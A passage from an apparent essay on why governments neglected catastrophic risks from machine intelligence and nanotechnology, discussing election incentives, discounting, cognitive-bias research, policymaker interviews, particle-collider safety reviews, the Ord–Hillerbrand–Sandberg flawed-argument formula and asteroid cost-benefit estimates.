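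The gap in official responsibility lasted long after the 2000s. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first completed in 2019, mapped the treaties and organisations that dealt with each global danger. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and €70 million a year. Space agencies and scientists shared asteroid data through a United Nations committee. But no international law directly governed the development of highly capable machine intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union held yearly meetings about AI, but its mandate covered telecommunications. Rhodes and Kemp also found that no central body was responsible for foreseeing global catastrophic risks or had the power to coordinate the response to them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI,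 but the panel cannot make rules.

Without a mandate, no official had a budget to defend or a career to build on these dangers, which helps to explain why the neglect lasted. It explains less well why nobody persuaded Congress to write a mandate, as scientists had done for asteroids.

### Elections and later generations

Voters give politicians little credit for prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. These were ordinary floods and storms, which voters knew would come again. Politicians could expect even less credit for preventing a kind of disaster that had never happened.

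Official methods of weighing costs and benefits also favour the near future. In 2003 the White House budget office told American agencies to discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. Preventing $1 trillion of damage in 100 years' time is worth $52 billion today at 3%, but only about $1.2 billion at 7%. However, the office also let agencies use a lower rate alongside these when a decision would affect later generations.

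Discounting matters much less over a few decades. The same $1 trillion of damage 20 years away is worth about $554 billion today at 3% and $258 billion at 7%. Joy expected the new dangers on roughly that timescale, so an official who believed him would have had a strong case for acting even at the higher rate. Short political terms were still an obstacle, because 20 years is a long time for someone who faces an election in two. The astronomers had overcome that obstacle, and Congress had set deadlines of ten and 15 years for the asteroid searches.

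### What research funders rewarded

Officials depend on scholars to tell them which dangers are real, and scholars had their own reasons to avoid studying these dangers. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, when Oxford closed it. According to Sandberg (2024), academic funders prefer work that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, none of which the institute had when it began.

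The Future of Humanity Institute started because of one donor, James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing who had also funded a new school at Oxford to study the problems of the century. The initial funding was for three years. The institute then had only three paid researchers besides Nick Bostrom, and their first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Anders Sandberg recalled that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Outside academics on the appointment panels also influenced whom they could hire.

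Sandberg's account is an insider's, and research groups tend to think that funders undervalue their work, but the contrast with nuclear winter supports him. Robock and Toon could study an extreme catastrophe on ordinary grants because they were climate scientists using climate models, and other climate scientists could judge the work. A proposal on how a superhuman machine might escape control had no such reviewers. Computer scientists could assess the programming, but hardly any of them had thought about the rest of the problem.

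Bostrom had already suggested that the subject was probably neglected partly because it is speculative and interdisciplinary. He added that people may dislike thinking seriously about something so depressing. That seems a weaker explanation, since scholars have written extensively about nuclear war and plague, which are also depressing.

### Biases in judging risk

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why more people were not doing something about an existential risk if it was real. He offered a psychological answer in his other chapter of the 2008 book. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft of that chapter, described experiments on systematic errors of reasoning and suggested that the same errors affect how people think about extinction. For example, people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can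 happen. Since nobody remembers an extinction, people may similarly underestimate the chance of one.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a study in which researchers told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, which nets could prevent, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for the nets. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil, and their feelings about that picture determine how much they would pay, however many birds are dying. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, a danger that might kill 100 million people does not seem ten times as urgent as one that might kill 10 million.

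The bird experiment was not very good. The economist Richard Carson explained its problems in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). The researchers handed out questionnaires in Atlanta shopping malls. They also described the losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which made the three sound similar. The oil company Exxon had paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it stood to gain if courts distrusted such surveys. Carson had an interest on the other side, since he had led a survey for the state of Alaska that put a value on the damage.

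Two other researchers repeated the questionnaire with 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the number of birds. But Carson showed that two very large answers had distorted the averages. Without them the averages were $54, $62 and $88, which at least rise with the number of birds. He also listed more than 30 studies, some of them his own, in which people offered more for a larger benefit.

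People do notice scale, but perhaps not enough. Even in Carson's version of the figures, a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by only about 64%. Desvousges, who had led the original bird study, Mathews and Train (2012) pointed out in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that most such studies test only whether people offer more for a larger benefit, and that very few make it possible to judge whether the increase is large enough. A small offer is not always a mistake, either. In a Kentucky survey, people offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could save them all. Someone who would pay little to prevent human extinction may similarly doubt that it can be prevented.

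The evidence about human lives is also mixed. Yudkowsky cited a 1997 paper which found that people care less about saving a fixed number of lives when many more are at risk. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the paper's experiments with a total of 4,799 people. They got the same result in both repeats of one experiment, but the opposite result in all three repeats of the other, where people preferred to save the smaller proportion.

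Another experiment may be closer to a government official's position. In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When the other two people in the room were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of subjects reported it. Yudkowsky (2008) attributed this to each person in a group feeling less responsible and concluding from the others' calm faces that nothing is wrong. Governments that saw no other government worrying about machine intelligence might have drawn the same conclusion.

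Later research has limited this finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of many earlier experiments in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies. It also cites a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which someone stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But a street fight is obviously an emergency. The danger from a machine that nobody had built was less clear, more like smoke under a door that might be steam.

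Results from laboratory volunteers also may not apply to government departments. In one famous test, 88 students read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and 89% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that far fewer people made this mistake when they could win a little money for the right answer, and fewer still when they could talk it over with others. Officials can also talk over their judgments, since they work in committees and have analysts to correct them.

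The Linda error makes a detailed story seem more likely than a vague one. Grey goo was a very detailed story, so the error could even have helped the people who worried about emerging technologies. Yudkowsky warned readers not to use research on bias only against their opponents. Bias probably made every extreme danger harder to take seriously, including asteroids, so it cannot be the main reason that governments treated machine intelligence differently.

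### Too speculative to fund

A sceptic's simpler explanation is that officials heard about these dangers, thought them too speculative, and spent the money on something else. This is largely what happened with nanotechnology after the scientific academies advised Congress and the British government.

There is much less evidence of any official decision about machine intelligence. The American government paid for a lot of AI research in the 2000s, but it commissioned no major study of whether people might lose control of AI. A scientific society, rather than the government, organised the 2009 panel at Asilomar. In 2007 a study of nanotechnology for Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the idea of a singularity, but no programme followed. Some officials had probably dismissed the idea, and others had probably come across it only in films. Yudkowsky complained that reporters who wrote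 about AI kept mentioning the *Terminator* films, which probably made the subject harder for officials to raise in budget discussions.

"Speculative" could mean that a disaster was very unlikely, or only that nobody knew how likely it was. The second is a much better reason to fund research than to refuse it, but in practice it counted against the new dangers just as heavily as the first. When a NASA team proposed a search for smaller asteroids in 2003, it could compare the cost with the expected damage, but nobody could make that comparison for machine intelligence.

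Sceptics also had a fair point about precedent, since people can imagine any number of disasters and no government could afford to research them all. But governments could have afforded to ask a few experts which ones deserved a closer look.

### Official reports on emerging risks

Three international bodies tried to look ahead. In 2003 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century*, which examined threats to the systems that societies depend on, such as health services, transport and communications. The OECD chose five groups of hazards: natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, contaminated food and terrorism. It expected new technology, crowded cities and closer links between countries to change these hazards and make some of them worse. All five had already killed people,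 and none involved a technology that did not yet exist.

The International Risk Governance Council came closer to addressing these dangers. It was set up in Geneva in 2003, with help from the Swiss government, as a foundation to improve how the world handles risks that cross borders or fall between institutions. In 2006 it published a paper on nanotechnology by Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, and Mihail Roco, who helped design the American nanotechnology programme. They divided the technology into four generations. The first was simple materials such as coatings, which were already on sale, and the fourth was "molecular nanosystems", which they expected to begin appearing around 2015. Renn and Roco saw that the later generations would need different rules from the first and recommended preparing for them early. But they focused mostly on health, ethics and public trust, and did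 not examine how such systems might end civilisation.

For its 2007 report, the World Economic Forum asked experts to rate the likelihood and severity of 23 global risks over the next ten years. Nanotechnology was on the list, but the danger described was that common particles in paint, clothes and cosmetics might damage people's health. Machine intelligence was not on the list. The top band for economic damage started at $1 trillion, so a severe recession would have fallen in the same band as the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a clear global catastrophe was ten times higher.

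The ten-year limit excluded most of what Joy and Bostrom feared. It suited the forum's readers, who were mainly business leaders and politicians, and its partners, which included the insurance company Swiss Re. Insurers have a professional interest in very large losses, but human extinction would leave no claims to pay. The forum's surveys have since changed considerably. In its January 2026 report, the harmful effects of AI ranked 30th among risks for the next two years but fifth for the next ten.

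### What policymakers thought

Few researchers have asked officials directly how they see these dangers. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and the end of 2020. Some were civil servants at the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups. All dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophic risks. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what stood in the way.

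The interviewees doubted the existing safeguards but not the dangers. A specialist in AI policy did not know what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. In late 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, an epidemiologist who had advised governments said that the world would probably take pandemics seriously only after something had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism.

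Several of them described the problems with mandates and short terms as insiders. According to one international civil servant, staff at the World Bank and the WHO respond to instructions from member states, the daily news and agencies competing for the same budget. The head of one non-governmental organisation feared that strict rules in one country would send businesses to another. A former government researcher thought lack of time also mattered, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

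The subject also had an image problem. One interviewee preferred to call it "tail end risk mitigation", saying that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders, who would think it "too far out". Another hoped that in three to five years people could mention the subject to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". This partly supports the sceptical explanation, but it suggests that officials were reacting to how the subject sounded at least as much as to the arguments.

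Nathan and Hyams spoke to sixteen people, too few to represent all policymakers, and did not claim otherwise. They found them through trusted contacts and people those contacts knew, so they were more likely to reach officials who already took an interest. They also spoke to them a decade or more after the period when the gap opened. Memories of the 2000s would have been more useful, but nobody seems to have collected them.

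Nathan and Hyams concluded that some of the neglect came from rivalry between countries and the pressure of elections, which are hard to change. The rest was more accidental, because busy people had no time for a subject that nobody had assigned to them. One interviewee had persuaded a senior aide in Congress to take an aspect of catastrophic risk more seriously. The member of Congress didn't care about the issue or understand it, but the aide changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on ethics.

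## How did researchers estimate dangers that had never occurred?

Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters on the Earth and the Moon, which show how often objects of each size have struck in the past, and by using telescopes to count the objects still in nearby orbits. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) gives rough frequencies: an object 50 metres across hits the Earth once every few centuries, one of 1 to 2 kilometres once every 100,000 to 1 million years, and one of 10 kilometres once every 50 to 100 million years.

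Estimates of expected deaths from asteroids fell as the search for them went on. Open Philanthropy cites a 2003 NASA estimate that asteroids would cause about 150 expected deaths a year by 2008. The National Research Council put the figure at 91 in 2010, and a scientist whose work the Council had used suggested 64 in 2012. Part of the fall presumably came from the search, because most of the asteroids astronomers tracked turned out to be on safe paths.

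Molecular nanotechnology and superhuman machine intelligence had no record of past disasters. Physicists had a similar problem when people asked whether a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. They worked harder on that question than anyone had on the risk from nanotechnology or machine intelligence, and the argument over their answers shows the uses and limits of such estimates.

### The fears about Brookhaven

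Physicists designed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the machine might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another possibility, which he called "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how safety questions then spread through the media until the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

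Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues considered three possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, first released in October 1999 and revised the next year. They found a black hole the easiest to dismiss because, even on generous assumptions, gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force.

The second fear was that a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a more stable vacuum, which would spread and destroy everything it reached. Physicists think that a vacuum can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice, and ours might not be the most stable one.

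Wilczek had raised the third possibility, a "strangelet". Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, and some theorists thought such matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If a strangelet had a negative electric charge, it would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb part of it. It might then become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. This could continue until the whole Earth had turned into strange matter.

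Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for this disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, small pieces of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make one, and that strangelet would have to be negatively charged. They thought each condition unlikely. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an odd kind of atom.

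### The evidence from the Moon

The physicists also wanted evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing violent collisions for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many had happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. About 10⁴⁷ were comparable to those in Brookhaven's collider, and none had destroyed the vacuum. The collider would add only 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years.

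To estimate the danger from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has an iron-rich surface and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Roughly 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had happened there. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and would probably break up in the lunar soil, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest. They therefore counted only one lunar collision in a million, which left 10²². Since the Moon has survived, the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet is probably below about 1 in 10²². Multiplying by the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in the collider's life gives a limit of 1 in 50 billion.

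That calculation treats iron as a good enough substitute for gold and uses collisions with less energy than Brookhaven's. The limit becomes much weaker if the natural collisions have to resemble the experiment more closely:

| Lunar collisions counted | Highest risk over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, Brookhaven's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
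| Gold on iron, Brookhaven's energy | No useful limit |

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three theorists with links to the European particle physics laboratory CERN, made harsher assumptions in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They supposed that collisions made strangelets only at rest, in which case the Moon's survival could not show that colliders were safe. They looked instead at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Strangelets left drifting there would eventually end up inside new stars and make them explode, and astronomers see only a few stars explode per galaxy every thousand years. This put an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of disaster over ten years. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the argument did not cover strangelets that lasted only a fraction of a second, which could start to grow inside the Earth but would decay in space long before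 a star formed.

Jaffe and colleagues thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster, and that anyone willing to assume strange enough physics could explain away any observation. So they did not base their conclusion on any of these limits. The collider began operating in 2000.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The physicist Adrian Kent of Cambridge University thought his colleagues had misjudged how small a risk needed to be. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied their limits by the world's population of about 6 billion. A risk of 1 in 50 million gives an expected loss of 120 lives, and 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

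Some of the original reassurances were wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk was equivalent to 1 in 500 million a year, which allowed a high probability of destroying the planet over that time. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed the phrase, improved the calculation, and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

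Kent then compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which did not allow a yearly risk above 1 in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Six billion people are 1.2 billion times as many, so equal treatment would require a yearly risk of destroying the world below about 1 in a quadrillion (a million billion). Dar and colleagues' limit was about 2 million times higher than that. Counting future generations, which Kent roughly put at 10 billion people at a time for the next billion years, would require the permitted risk to be another 10 million times lower.

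Other physicists were not convinced. Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an existing danger does not justify adding another, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway.

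The reviewers' better defence, which Kent accepted, was that the figures were upper limits and the true risk could be zero. He asked only whether the limits were reassuring without the theory, not whether the theory was enough by itself. His criticism therefore shows that the public was told to take comfort from figures that should not have reassured anyone, but not that the collider was dangerous, or even that starting it was a mistake.

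### What survival can prove

Another problem with using survival as evidence was that nobody would be here to notice if something had destroyed the Earth. People will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, which is known as an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that cosmic disasters might typically sterilise a region like ours every 10,000 years, and that the Earth might have been extremely lucky.

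*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that the same effect can distort the geological record, erasing or skewing what people can learn from past catastrophes on Earth. The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate because astronomers can measure their numbers directly.

Researchers can get around the problem by looking at places whose destruction would have left observers on Earth alive. The other planets have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. But a vacuum bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody on Earth could see that it had destroyed another planet until the bubble reached Earth too.

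For that case, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used the date the Earth formed. If bubbles were common, few parts of the universe would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and reduced the later numbers to allow for destruction. If regions lasted less than about 1.1 billion years on average, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less often than about once in a billion years.

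They then used this to calculate an upper limit on the risk from accelerators. The Brookhaven review implied that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so the risk had to be below 1 in a trillion a year. With 6 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of less than 0.006 lives a year.

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, rejected this argument because the date of the Earth's formation is evidence only about disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming. A vacuum bubble might have done that, but a strangelet or black hole that passed through the area before the Earth formed would probably have kept going. The factor of 1,000 was also unreliable because it could be as low as 10 on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions. Even a risk of 1 in a trillion was about 1,000 times what Kent's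 comparison with nuclear waste would allow.

Kent's objection to the dating argument seems right for strangelets and black holes, though old stars and other planets provide separate evidence about both. It weakens the argument about vacuum decay much less. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their limit did not cover engineered organisms, nanotechnology or nuclear war. These have no natural equivalent, so researchers studying the emerging technologies had no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival.

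### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN commissioned its own review before it finished the Large Hadron Collider, a much more powerful machine. Six physicists, one of whom worked at CERN, wrote *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos et al., 2003). The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat", Physics World reported in 2008. By then, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop the collider from starting.

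In an update requested by CERN, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy had hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the collider's two main detectors, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole experiment about 100,000 times on the Earth alone. On the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, they had done so about a billion times.

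Black holes now needed more attention, because some theories with extra dimensions of space suggested that the collider might make tiny ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. Ellis and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong. Most of the black holes would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays. But uncharged ones made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while those made by the collider might stay inside it.

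Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed that possibility in a companion paper. In some of the theories, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. In the others, it would grow quickly, but cosmic rays would also have made such black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even uncharged ones. Those stars would have disappeared long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

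Ellis and colleagues assessed the danger from strangelets using results from Brookhaven, where particles had appeared in the proportions predicted by a simple theory based on temperature. Under the same theory, the new collider would be even less likely to make strangelets. Five more physicists checked the documents for the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, and the full committee endorsed the safety review. The collider has run since 2009, apart from planned shutdowns, without destroying the Earth. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because no one would have survived to observe the alternative.

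The 2008 review was much stronger than Brookhaven's because it did not depend on a single line of reasoning. Its weakness was that physicists had again assessed their own field. Four of the five authors worked at CERN, and none had training in risk analysis.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher than that.

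Kent had made a similar point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). He argued that scientists usually ignore an idea with at most a 1% chance of being right, which is reasonable in everyday research, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the world is at stake.

Three researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute turned this into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. A disaster could happen whether the argument was sound or not, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

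P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of a disaster, X, if the safety argument, A, is sound. A safety report gives only this number. To find P(X), the overall probability of a disaster, a reader also needs to know how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely a disaster is if it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks very good, so a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and that the chance of disaster would be only 1 in 1,000 if it were. The reader's total risk is then just under 1 in a billion from the case where the argument is sound, plus 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, from the case where it is flawed. This total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

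If the physicists refined the same argument until it gave a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰, the total risk would still be about 1 in a million. A second, independent argument that also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would reduce the total to about 2 in a billion, because the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. The several layers of the 2008 black hole argument were therefore worth more than a single calculation with a smaller answer, although they were not fully independent because they shared a good deal of physics.

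A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The mistake may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they had expected at most 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

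Dar and colleagues' argument about exploding stars had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far above the risk it was meant to rule out. Ord and colleagues also treated the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described as an actual flaw in the Brookhaven case, one that nobody noticed for the collider's first five years.

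Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, using numbers they stressed were only illustrative. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, which is already generous, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million, given a world population of 6.5 billion. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without further argument, and they wanted more analysis by people from several disciplines.

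The formula is elementary probability, so the disagreement is about the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A slip in an engineer's calculation rarely means that the bridge will fall. Jaffe and colleagues had made the same point about strangelets, writing that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the original estimate of 1 in a billion hardly changes. Nobody has data on the chance of disaster given a flaw. Ord and colleagues showed that a tiny probability that rests on a single argument deserves little trust, but they did not show that the collider was too risky.

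Some readers worried that the same reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible way for dropping the pencil to end the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also considered the chance that their own paper was wrong. Even if a reader gave it only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate of 1 in a billion in their example would rise to about 1 in 10 million.

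The formula matters more for molecular nanotechnology than for colliders. Smalley was certain that assemblers were impossible, but his argument had been checked far less than the collider reviews, and the chance that it was flawed was surely far above 1 in 1,000. An official who took his verdict to mean that the probability was zero made the mistake that Ord and colleagues described.

### Posner's sum for the collider

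Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, tried to put a dollar value on such dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that governments were doing too little about four of them: asteroids, strangelets, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review of the book, however, Posner quickly set aside self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance, and he left both out of his calculations.

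Posner estimated the cost of the Earth's destruction at $600 trillion. He took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. He chose such a low value because he thought people care much less about a death when its probability is tiny. He put the yearly chance of a strangelet disaster at 1 in 10 million, so the expected loss was $60 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3%, this comes to about $500 million.

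The collider cost $1.7 billion in present value. Posner guessed that its research was worth $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion over the decade, which left a net benefit of roughly $400 million. Subtracting $500 million for the risk turned this into a net loss of about $100 million, so on these figures the collider was not worth building.

The assumed probability matters most. Posner chose a figure between the two review teams' upper limits, so he treated an upper limit as an estimate. With Dar and colleagues' limit of 1 in 500 million a year, the cost of the risk falls to $10 million and the collider is worth building. With the most favourable Brookhaven limit, it falls to $10,000. A more usual value for a life would instead multiply the cost by at least 40. The benefit was also a guess. Parson pointed out that if the research were worth $200 million a year, the collider would fail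 the cost-benefit test even with no risk.

Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, told The Harvard Crimson that this kind of analysis is useful only if the risk is not zero. That is too strict, because someone who is unsure whether the risk is zero still has to make a decision. But Posner's calculation could not settle that decision, because a reasonable person could choose inputs that gave either answer.

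Posner compared the $4 million then spent on asteroids each year with the $3 quadrillion he estimated would be lost if a 2-kilometre one hit Earth. That spending would make sense only if the yearly chance of such an impact were about 1 in 750 million. Astronomers thought it was about 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher. Even if Posner's inputs were wrong by a factor of 100, the case for spending more would hold, provided that more spending could reduce the danger.

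### The price of asteroid defence

Jason Matheny, a public health researcher, made the most widely cited estimate for asteroids in his 2007 article "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction". He imagined a $20 billion system that would find and deflect dangerous asteroids for a century. An extinction-level impact had about a 1 in a million chance of happening in that time, and the system would halve that chance. If humanity otherwise lasted another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at a time, extinction would eliminate 16 quadrillion years of life. Cutting the risk by 1 in 2 million would therefore save 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 each.

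Almost all of this value comes from people who have not been born. If Matheny had counted only the 10 billion people alive at the time, with perhaps 40 years left each, the system would have saved 200,000 years of life at $100,000 each. Rich countries sometimes pay that much for medical treatment, but it is no longer exceptionally good value.

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, revised the estimate using the roughly $600 million that governments had actually spent on the search. Newberry considered two cases, the first of which leaves out future generations. An object of 1 to 10 kilometres has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a century and would kill about 1.9 billion people. If finding it in advance gives a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths, the search saves 19,000 expected lives at about $31,600 each.

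The second case is extinction. An object at least 10 kilometres across has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting Earth in a century, and Newberry estimated a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone. If humanity's future on Earth would contain 100 trillion people, the search costs about $18,000 for each life saved. If people spread through the solar system, each dollar saves around 500 million lives. The two results differ only because they assume different futures for humanity.

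Newberry was much less optimistic than Matheny. At 80 years to a life, Matheny's $2.50 per year of life is $200 per life, about a ninetieth of Newberry's $18,000. Newberry's search was far cheaper than Matheny's system, but Matheny assumed that the largest impacts would certainly cause extinction and that his system would stop half of them. Newberry's 1 in 20 was a placeholder, and he left it out of his estimate for finishing the search. That estimate, $75,000 per life, assumes that finding an asteroid is enough to save everyone. Keeping the 1 in 20 would raise it to $1.5 million.

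Value estimates for even the best-measured catastrophe are very uncertain when people disagree about what a life is worth or how many lives to count. According to Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, researchers who recently evaluated asteroid detection found that the value assigned to a life affected their results more than any other input, and that published values ranged from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

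### Asking experts to guess

Machine intelligence and nanotechnology had no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so people asked experts for their opinions. The best-known estimate came from Martin Rees in *Our Final Century* (2003), a book on dangers from terrorism, laboratory accidents and new technology. He gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100 without a serious setback. This was his judgement, not a calculation, and it concerned setbacks to civilisation, so it does not imply a 50% chance of extinction.

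Rees made one prediction that people could check, betting $1,000 that by 2020 a biological accident or attack would have killed a million people. COVID-19 killed more than that in 2020 alone, but scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory.

The Future of Humanity Institute tried to collect more opinions at the Oxford conference where Mangano spoke. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the participants' median guesses for disasters before 2100:

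| Cause | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
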